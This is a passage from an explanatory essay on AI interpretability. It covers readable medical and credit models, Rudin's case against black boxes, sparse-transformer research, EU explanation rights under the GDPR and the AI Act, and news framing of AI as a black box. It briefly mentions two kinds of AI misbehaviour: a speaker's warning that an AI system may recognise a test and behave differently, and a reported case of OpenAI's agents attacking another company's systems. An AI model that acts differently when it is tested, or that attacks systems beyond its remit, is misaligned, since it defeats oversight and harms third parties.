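Caruana and colleagues compared this model with several others by measuring how often each one gave a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. They also tested the models on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

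| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier errors) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Readable model, single facts only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Readable model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network. But the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the best readable model. These scores can't measure the benefit of correcting the asthma error, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. A corrected model might score slightly worse and still be safer.

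Reading the model revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma, and the 1990s project had missed both. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because the data recorded every rate between 40 and 120 as zero.

Understanding a readable model still takes knowledge of the subject. The graph shows that asthma lowers the score, but only someone familiar with hospitals could explain why. Size is also a difficulty. The model for the second problem has 4,456 contributions, which nobody is likely to keep in mind at once, so Caruana and colleagues described it through three patients and the six largest contributions for each. Anyone can still list exactly what went into a single prediction.

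### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Engineers often explain an opaque model by training a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is a mistake when the decisions are important. If the imitation always matched the original, a bank could use it and discard the black box. But an imitation that matches 90 percent of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the bank cannot know whether to trust it for a particular loan applicant.

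An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of it that relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history vary with race in the data, so race could help a model imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS never used it.

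Yampolskiy starts from almost the same dilemma and concludes that some AI decisions will always be beyond human understanding, while Rudin concludes that people should use a different model. She suggests that the law should go beyond requiring explanations and forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The dilemma is most convincing when a company gives someone an explanation without saying how often such explanations are wrong. It is less convincing when applied to working explanations such as the account of the Dallas circuit, which nobody offers as a replacement for the model.

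### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's advice would be of little use if readable models were usually less accurate. Her main example of one that is not has just three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. Its opacity comes from secrecy, so the comparison is little help in judging neural networks.

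A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to the bank's problem. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues entered a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the data.

Rudin accounts for such ties with the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 past borrowers, and the best one classifies 850 of them correctly. A different sample of borrowers could easily have changed that score by ten, so the bank has little reason to prefer the best model to one that gets 840 right. Many very different models might do that well, and the more there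 are, the more likely at least one is simple enough to read.

Noise in the data tends to make the Rashomon set larger. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. A complicated model can fit the effects of these events in the training data, but that doesn't help it predict what new applicants will do, so it loses much of its advantage over a simple one. In 2018 Rudin only suspected that large Rashomon sets were common. In August 2026 she said in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* that she and her collaborators had proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

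Someone still has to find the simple model. The program that produced the three rules looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. This kind of search is very hard in the worst case, like the searches for minimal circuits, but the program solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

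In the interview, Rudin accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical scan. She also says that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

The argument from noise is also less helpful for language. A few facts about a borrower support only a limited number of reliable patterns. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right about how much a network must store to deal with the everyday world, no short list of rules will match a chatbot.

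### Training a language model with few connections

Engineers can still try to make a large network easier to understand. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

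They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The complete circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, which are the smallest parts the researchers counted.

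Another circuit tracks whether a list of items is inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers used this explanation to predict that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close the brackets wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers thought the method was unlikely ever to produce a leading model, though they hoped to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They also acknowledged that more capable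 models might work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", as the limit view predicts.

### Follow-ups in 2026

A replication in February, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that the method for isolating them can mislead. Its author looked for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when", a pointless task the model had never learned. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95 percent of the answers right, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also did a different job in the isolated circuit than in the full model. These faults are in how researchers extract circuits, and they don't show whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

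In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided that problem by studying single weights. They switched off one weight at a time, had an AI model describe the passages where this made a difference, and tested the description on new text. They found reliable descriptions for about 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helped, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

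In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In a model trained on children's stories, they let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at once. An AI model then used written descriptions of the neurons to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 percent for guessing. They found that making a model moderately wider could make up for having fewer active neurons, but their largest models are still tiny compared with a chatbot.

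Guide Labs has built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, with eight billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how the company labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its internal activity into these named concepts, further unnamed ones and a remainder. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts, much as a patient's risk score is in the pneumonia model. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times as much computation. In the company's experiments, the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow with scale.

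But the concept module contains only 4 percent of the weights. The rest of the model is a largely conventional network that determines how active each concept is. The pneumonia model's sum starts from facts that doctors can check, such as age and temperature, while Steerling's starts from the results of a long computation that nobody can read. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, also questions whether the named concepts drive the model's decisions, since training it to match the labels could make it look more interpretable than it is. The exact sum shows that the concepts affect the output, but not that each concept matches its label.

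Even Steerling has only about a ninth as many weights as Chinchilla, the model whose circuits DeepMind researchers studied in 2023. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers still find it hard to keep models with few connections readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. None of these projects has produced a model that has the abilities of a leading chatbot and workings that people can read from input to output.

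## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

European law already requires companies to explain some automated decisions, even when nobody can read the model behind them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what those words require.

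### A good score and a refusal

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

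It had told CK very little. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score also contradicted the refusal, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined to do so on the grounds that the agency had explained enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK challenged the City's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed:

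- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then check whether the agency's explanation was true. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires, and what should happen if some of it is a trade secret.

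### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use their other GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and to have a person intervene. They can't make good use of those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision.

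A company therefore cannot comply by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. A list of the 50,000 weights in a bank's loan network would fail for the same reason. But the Court added that complexity does not release a company from the duty to explain.

The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also held that if the profiling behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, the agency had to explain the difference. The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item, so the Vienna court still had to decide exactly what CK should get.

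The Court ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores. An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case. Even after such a review, trade secrecy may keep a scoring system opaque to the customer.

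Two fines in Germany give an idea of the kinds of explanation regulators reject. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company had automatically refused credit cards to people with good credit (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000*, 2025) and answered their questions with boilerplate (datenschutz notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*). In Berlin, a bank refused a card to a customer with a high regular income. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and never addressed the customer's own case (MTR Legal, *Bank fined for GDPR breach*). Berlin's data protection authority fined it €300,000 (IAPP, *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*).

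### A refusal letter that might meet the standard

Suppose a bank's loan network takes six facts about each applicant and has just turned someone down. The bank could write:

> We refused your application for a loan of €28,000. A computer program made this decision without human involvement. It estimated a 14 percent risk that you would not repay, and we refuse loans when the estimate is above 8 percent. The program used six facts: your income (€31,000 a year), the amount you asked for, your other debts (€2,000), your missed payments in the past two years (two), your time in your job (four years) and your time at your address (one year). The missed payments come from a credit agency's records, and the other facts come from your application form. We would have approved the loan if you had missed no payments, if you had asked for €16,000 or less, or if you had earned at least €52,000. We would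 still have refused it if you had missed one payment instead of two. No change to your debts, your time in your job or your time at your address would have been enough by itself. If any of these facts are wrong, or if you disagree with the decision, you can write to us, and a member of staff who can change the decision will look at it again.

To write this letter, the bank has to know which facts the network received, where they came from, what the network estimated and what the cut-off was. It also has to know how the estimate changes with the facts, which it can find out by rerunning the network with different inputs. It doesn't need to know what any neuron detects, which circuits were active or how training produced the weights.

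The fourth paragraph of the letter is accurate even if nobody understands the network, because it describes what the network does when the bank changes the inputs. This is an advantage over a score for the importance of each fact, which may not show whether a higher income would help. The applicant can also act on it. Someone who never missed a payment knows which record to dispute, and someone who could manage with €16,000 knows to ask for less.

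A strict judge might still object that the letter lists outcomes without stating the "principles" behind them. The Court's remark about different data suggests such a list can be enough, but the Court left that decision to national courts.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are *solely* automated, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer looks at the network's estimate and then makes a real decision, the right doesn't cover the applicant. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, partly fills this gap with a second right to an explanation.

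Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, even if a person makes the final decision. The list includes systems used in employment, education, access to essential services and credit scoring of individuals. It also includes systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

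The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. The deployer has to provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer had refused the applicant in the example, the letter would also have to explain what the officer did with the 14 percent estimate.

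| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated | Based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system |
| Who must explain | The organisation in charge of the personal data | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
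| When it applies | Already | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore applies from 2 August 2026, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows is the default for provisions without a date of their own.

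Read literally, then, the right already exists. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For Annex III systems, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems, so nobody can use Article 86 against it. An applicant could reply that credit scoring is already on the list and that the legislators left Article 86 alone. Neither text settles the point, but the bank seems to have the better argument, because a system on the list is not automatically high-risk and the postponed rules contain the exceptions.

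According to the amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the later date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This limit appears to cover the organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. A private bank that keeps its 2026 scoring system unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems intended for their use into compliance.

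The GDPR right continues to apply in the meantime, and Article 86 applies only where the GDPR right does not. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, therefore expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, is more ambitious in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) and wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively.

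### What the rules assume about explainability

Both laws require an explanation of a decision, not a complete explanation of the system, so a company could comply even if the limit view were correct about its network as a whole. But the laws assume that every decision they cover has a short, intelligible and true explanation that the company can find. Yampolskiy would deny this for some decisions. If he is right, the Court's position on complexity implies that the company would bear the consequences, because it could not lawfully leave the decision unexplained.

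The more immediate danger is that a company will send an explanation that is readable but wrong. Some methods for explaining networks produce equally convincing results for random networks, so a bank could mislead its customers without intending to. CK noticed the problem only because the score she received contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a poor score with plausible but false reasons, she would have had no cause for suspicion.

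The refusal letter is safer, but it can mislead by omission. Suppose missed payments count much more heavily against an applicant who has also been in a job for only a short time. The letter would be correct about each change on its own but would omit their combined effect. If each of the six facts has 100 possible values, the bank needs 594 runs of the network to test every single change for one applicant, and about 147,000 more to test every change to two facts. A computer can easily do both. But there are a trillion possible applicants, and someone would still have to turn the results into a few sentences.

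A decision based on six boxes on a form is also relatively easy to explain. If an employer uses a large language model to rank job applications, the input is a letter and a CV, with no short list of facts to vary. Deleting one sentence might change the ranking because of what the sentence said or because the letter became shorter. A judge who obtained the model's weights would be no better able to explain the ranking than the engineers who already have them.

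### Whether the duty changes which models companies use

A defender of these laws can accept all of this and still argue that the duty to explain gives companies a reason to choose models they can explain. A company that has to state the principles it actually applied will find this much easier with a short table of points than with a neural network, though the GDPR does not go as far as the ban on some black boxes that Rudin proposed.

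SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, has made a change of this kind. Its older scores for different industries drew on more than 250 criteria, and Blasek (2025) cites a source that describes over 100 of them as partly hard to explain. The new score is the sum of points for 12 criteria, and the points for each are published. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reports that consumers can now calculate their own scores. The change also weakened SCHUFA's case for keeping its old method secret. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that judges saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to refuse a customer a detailed explanation when it had already promised full transparency for the new score.

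It is less clear how much of this the law caused. Blasek links the change to the Court of Justice's rulings and to political pressure, but notes that SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before the first of those rulings. The example also concerns a system that could be replaced with a readable one. Nothing in the Austrian judgment suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used a neural network either, and "equal weighting" sounds like a much simpler method. In both cases secrecy seems to have been a larger obstacle than limits of understanding, so neither shows what a court would accept from a company whose own engineers cannot explain its model.

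For tasks that only a large language model does well, a company may have no readable model to switch to. It could stop automating the decision, or keep using the model for recommendations and have an employee decide. If the employee really decides, the GDPR right no longer applies and the company has to give at most the explanation in Article 86. That explanation covers the model's role and the main elements of the decision, and the company might be able to give it without knowing why the model produced its recommendation.

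## What news reports and companies tell the public to expect

What people demand of an explanation depends partly on what they think is possible, and most of them learn that from news reports and AI companies. A loan applicant who has read that nobody will ever understand neural networks may accept a vague explanation from the bank, while one who has read that 99 percent of a network's neurons can be understood may suspect the bank of hiding something.

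### Eight statements from 2016 to 2026

In 2016, the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein wrote of neural networks that "nobody knows quite how they work" in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* Many of the researchers he interviewed hoped that theorists would find a single set of laws for how machines learn, as Newton did for motion. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought that any understanding might look more like evolutionary biology. The subheading read "some insist interpretation is impossible", but nobody quoted in the article went that far.

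Scientists interviewed that October for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* agreed that they didn't understand how neural networks work, but drew different lessons from this. Jeff Clune said that researchers were no closer to understanding the networks they had made than to understanding a human brain, and called for "hard science" to make the networks more robust. Hod Lipson expected computers to have trouble explaining themselves to people, and said that at some point "it's like explaining Shakespeare to a dog". Pierre Baldi advised scientists not to worry so much, since they trust their own brains all the time without knowing how those work.

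More recent statements usually say or imply that AI is not yet understood. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) described what training produces as "still" a bit of a mystery to engineers. In January 2026 MIT Technology Review chose mechanistic interpretability as one of its breakthrough technologies, which suggests that the editors didn't consider the research hopeless. In September Axios reported that AI's makers admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in a preview of a new model that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". That autumn 高 reported under a Chinese headline that AI is not a black box, while a speaker at a university AI Day said that it is, according to Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*.

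| Statement | What people do not understand | Who does not understand it | Yet or never | Action it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, 2016 | How networks work and when they will fail | Anyone | Both | Study networks as biologists study animals |
| Scientific American, 2016 | How networks reach their answers | Scientists, including the makers | Both | Caution, research or acceptance, depending on the speaker |
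| American Scientist, 2025 | The program that training produces | Engineers | Yet | Work out what a scientific explanation must answer |
| MIT Technology Review, January 2026 | The computations inside trained models | Researchers | Yet, judging by the choice | Pursue interpretability |
| Axios, September 2026 | How models think and what they can do | The companies that make them | Yet | More research and, by implication, more oversight |
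| Altman in Axios, September 2026 | The consequences of very capable AI | Anyone | Neither | None stated |
| Headline by 高, October 2026 | One neuron in 100 | Nobody specified | Nearly solved | Stop treating AI as a black box |
| Quiz answer in Henry, November 2026 | How AI systems work | Anyone | Neither | Caution, since the talk was about existential risk |

Unlike the others, Altman's statement is about AI's effects on society. Engineers could trace every circuit in a model and still not know how it would affect employment or politics, so no amount of interpretability research would make his statement false.

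People who agree about how opaque AI is can recommend opposite things. Clune and Baldi both compared networks to brains, but Clune wanted research while Baldi wanted scientists to relax. Lipson's remark comes closest to saying that people will never understand AI, but it is milder than the headline BBC Future gave Beer's essay in 2023.

### From one layer to all of AI

Nick Cammarata's essay on readable neurons appeared on 15 October 2026. The next morning, DeepTech深科技 asked in a headline whether AI was about to crack its own black box, and gave the share of explainable neurons as 90 percent. By evening, 高 had published a version that raised the share to 99 percent and dropped the question mark.

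Both numbers come from Cammarata's essay. The 90 percent is the estimate for neuron poles in a language model, while the 99 percent refers only to the last layer of the redesigned InceptionV1, an image classifier. The article identifies this source correctly, so a reader who read past the headline could correct the headline's error.

The headline broadens the finding in three ways. It omits the layer, so the claim covers a whole network. It omits the type of model, so the claim covers all of AI, including the chatbots that most readers have in mind. It also replaces "people can interpret the neurons" with "AI is not a black box", which extends the claim to everything the neurons do together.

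The first step does little harm, because Cammarata found the whole image model broadly understandable. The second is more serious, because Cammarata gives a lower figure for a language model. The third adds the most, since even Cammarata considers the role of combinations of neurons an open question. Landymore (2026) took the same step in English in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, which introduces the essay as an argument that people can precisely map how AI models "think".

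An accurate headline would have been something like "Researcher can interpret nearly every neuron in one layer of an image model".

### Two claims in one quiz answer

In his talk at the AI Day, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand how systems like GPT or Claude work. The choices included computer scientists, mathematicians, employees of the big AI companies, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The answer slide read, "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!"

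Henry, an amateur researcher who gave a short talk at the same event, points out that this answer merges the claim that nobody can look inside a model with the claim that nobody fully understands what is there. A chatbot's users can't look inside, since they only send text and get text back, but anyone who has the model's weights can read its internal state layer by layer and switch parts off to see what changes. The second claim is true for everyone. Henry compares this to a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what the wiring does.

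Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect it, but only research can help them understand what they see. Someone who took the quiz answer literally might decide that inspecting a model is pointless, even though researchers found the Dallas circuit that way.

By asking about "fully" understanding a large language model, the question also gave the audience no way to learn that researchers have working explanations of some parts. Shoshany was right that nobody has a complete explanation, as Henry accepts. Henry adds that "no one" would be the right answer for brains too, and that neurosurgeons still operate on them.

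Shoshany was more careful on other slides, referring to a "very limited understanding" of what networks learn and warning that tests cannot guarantee an AI system has the goals its makers wanted, especially if it can recognise a test and behave differently. This argument holds even if AI is not strictly a black box, because engineers could see everything inside a system and still understand only some of it. Henry agrees with the argument and doubts that perfect understanding is achievable, but still wants people to build tools that get as close as possible.

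### What "grown", "MRI" and "microscope" suggest

Shoshany's slides describe modern AI systems as trained, or "grown", instead of programmed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also used the word "grown" when he told Axios that developers are less able to design specific behaviours in a model than in ordinary software. The word accurately describes where the weights come from. It also makes opacity seem natural, as it is in a living thing, which favours the view that opacity is an inherent limit. Yet botanists know a great deal about how plants grow, and farmers choose the seed and the soil. An AI company similarly chooses the training data, the training goal and the release date, which people can easily forget if they think of the model as something that grew.

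Amodei's "MRI for AI" analogy suggests that AI opacity is temporary. Doctors can find a tumour in a scan without understanding the whole body. But they know what a healthy body looks like, and nobody has a large language model known to be free of problems for comparison. Scans can also mislead, as when an fMRI scan of a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity.

Bornstein wrote in 2016 that scientists were applying the digital equivalents of "a microscope and scalpel" to networks. Ten years later, Google DeepMind was still describing its interpretability tools to the public as "a microscope" for looking inside models. The comparison suggests that the structure is already there and that a better lens will reveal it. This is roughly what Cammarata says happened with the cat-and-car neuron.

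Tools for inspecting a neural network can also add things to what they show. Jason Yosinski's program, which Bornstein describes, searches for the picture that most strongly activates a neuron. It produced ghostly but recognisable cat faces when Yosinski constrained it to the kind of structure found in real photographs. Without that constraint, the pictures often looked like static, so the cat faces came partly from the program itself.

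Lipson's dog analogy expresses the limit view most clearly because it places the obstacle in the learner. A dog couldn't understand Shakespeare even with a better edition. But the analogy assumes that a person studying a network is more like a dog than a student, which is what supporters of the limit view have to prove. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were more like students, though they learned only a little of its chess knowledge.

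It is hard to know how much these comparisons influence people. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites decades of psychological research in which metaphors changed people's behaviour without their noticing. That research dealt with subjects such as crime and illness, so it makes an effect on beliefs about AI plausible but doesn't prove one.

### Promises that attract money

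Sociologists have long studied how predictions about a technology affect its development. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to establish a framework for this work. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* is about how expectations arise and spread informally, rather than through official forecasting. According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), many ventures in science and technology depend on promises for their momentum, most of all when nobody has yet shown that the product is useful and investors have to keep funding it.

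Public predictions about interpretability can affect whether they come true. When Amodei set Anthropic's goal of having a diagnostic tool by 2027, the tool did not exist. Announcing such a goal can attract researchers and money, which makes the tool more likely to be built. A confident prediction that it will never be built could also help bring about that outcome, because funders who believed the prediction would not pay for research that might disprove it.

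Promises can also lead to disappointment. Brown describes people in the life sciences as buffeted between "cycles of hype and disappointment", and the reaction to Cammarata's essay could easily begin such a cycle. 高 quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who called it an important moment in the history of science and thought that making AI systems safe could now become ordinary science. A reader who expected that much might be just as hasty in taking the next setback as proof that AI is unknowable.

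### Whether mystery protects the makers

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) ask who benefits while a system remains mysterious. The title is their term for talk that presents deep learning as magical, because it lies outside present scientific knowledge, yet highly accurate at detecting people's identities, emotions and character. This supposed accuracy makes an explanation seem unnecessary, but it is hard to question while the system remains a mystery. If the system harms someone, its makers can claim they couldn't have known it would.

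Their main example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. The system was right 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women, compared with 61 and 54 percent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski found the result hard to explain. They suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than people can perceive, and speculated about hormones before birth.

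Campolo and Crawford object that an accuracy score took the place of a causal explanation, and distracted from whether anyone should build such a system when homosexuality is illegal in some countries. Wang and Kosinski defended the work by saying that companies and governments already seemed to be using similar systems, so the public needed a warning. That may justify publishing the result, but not explaining it as an ability beyond human perception. People choose their own photographs for a dating site, so the network could have picked up on grooming or camera angles, which humans can also see, and calling the ability superhuman discourages people from checking whether it did.

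The argument is weaker when Campolo and Crawford turn to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. After one beautiful and unexpected move, a reporter wrote of its "rather mysterious talents". Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was only doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play. This is true of how AlphaGo learned, but it does not explain why the move was good, so it is sometimes accurate to call a network mysterious.

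Other critics see more deliberate evasion. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) discuss claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. In the 2026 opinion piece *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame for a company's failures, such as poor security, onto its product. A company may well benefit from such language, but that alone doesn't prove it chose the words for that reason.

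Institutions cannot rely on opacity as a defence. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain a decision. Ellie Dobson, a data scientist quoted in Scientific American, remarked that the Bank of England couldn't say "the black box made me do it" if an interest-rate decision went wrong.

Campolo and Crawford are also sceptical of researchers who promise that understanding will come soon. They compare these researchers to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who argued in 1961 that machines needed only more time to take on tasks that seemed reserved for people. The comparison no longer works well, since machines now do many of those tasks. But even a correct promise of future understanding doesn't help someone a system misjudges today.

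### The case for admitting ignorance

A company that falsely claimed to understand its models would be harder to hold to account than one that admitted it did not, at least until something went wrong. Admitting ignorance can also be the first step towards removing it. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee when it swerved at a bridge. He did not know why, so he made explaining the network's behaviour part of his thesis. After extensive tests he found that the network had been using the roadside grass as a guide, and the bridge had disrupted this.

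Pomerleau's discovery also qualifies American Scientist's warning that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand. He could not fully explain the network, but he understood it well enough to identify the fault.

Customers who know that a model is opaque may also choose one they can understand. Bornstein describes how Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built an accurate neural network for an insurance company but could not explain it to them. Malioutov also offered a less accurate model based on readable rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that customers don't have to accept a model that nobody can explain.

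Altman wrote that no one fully understood the consequences, but OpenAI still released its new model two days later, which makes his admission less meaningful. According to Axios, OpenAI had slowed its most advanced training earlier that summer, but it did so to strengthen security because its agents had attacked another company's systems.

A warning can also protect the company that gives it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The disclosure is unusually frank, but it also makes it harder for investors to complain later that Anthropic hid the danger. Such a warning is more useful to the public, and harder to use as an excuse, if the company specifies what it does not know and what it will not do until it finds out.

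### Indirect evidence on trust and demand

The most useful experiment would have some people read that AI is not yet understood and others read that it never will be, then compare how much the two groups trust an AI system and what explanations they demand. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the available evidence is indirect.

Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment with a fake dating website whose AI gave better or worse results than users expected. How much users wanted to know about the system depended on how well it matched their expectations. If this is true more generally, news reports could change how much explanation people want by raising or lowering their expectations. But the experiment was about one website's performance, and reading that AI is opaque may have a different effect.

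*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the effect of having a language model explain visualisations of how an AI system had reached its decisions. With these explanations, people felt that they understood the system better, and they trusted it more. Each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with about 0.68 points more trust. The researchers concluded that the explanations increased trust by making people feel that they understood.

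That feeling could be just as strong after a fluent but false explanation. Optimistic headlines might similarly increase people's trust in AI systems that have not become any easier to understand or any safer. But the experiment did not test headlines, and people may respond differently to a general claim about AI than to an explanation of a particular decision.

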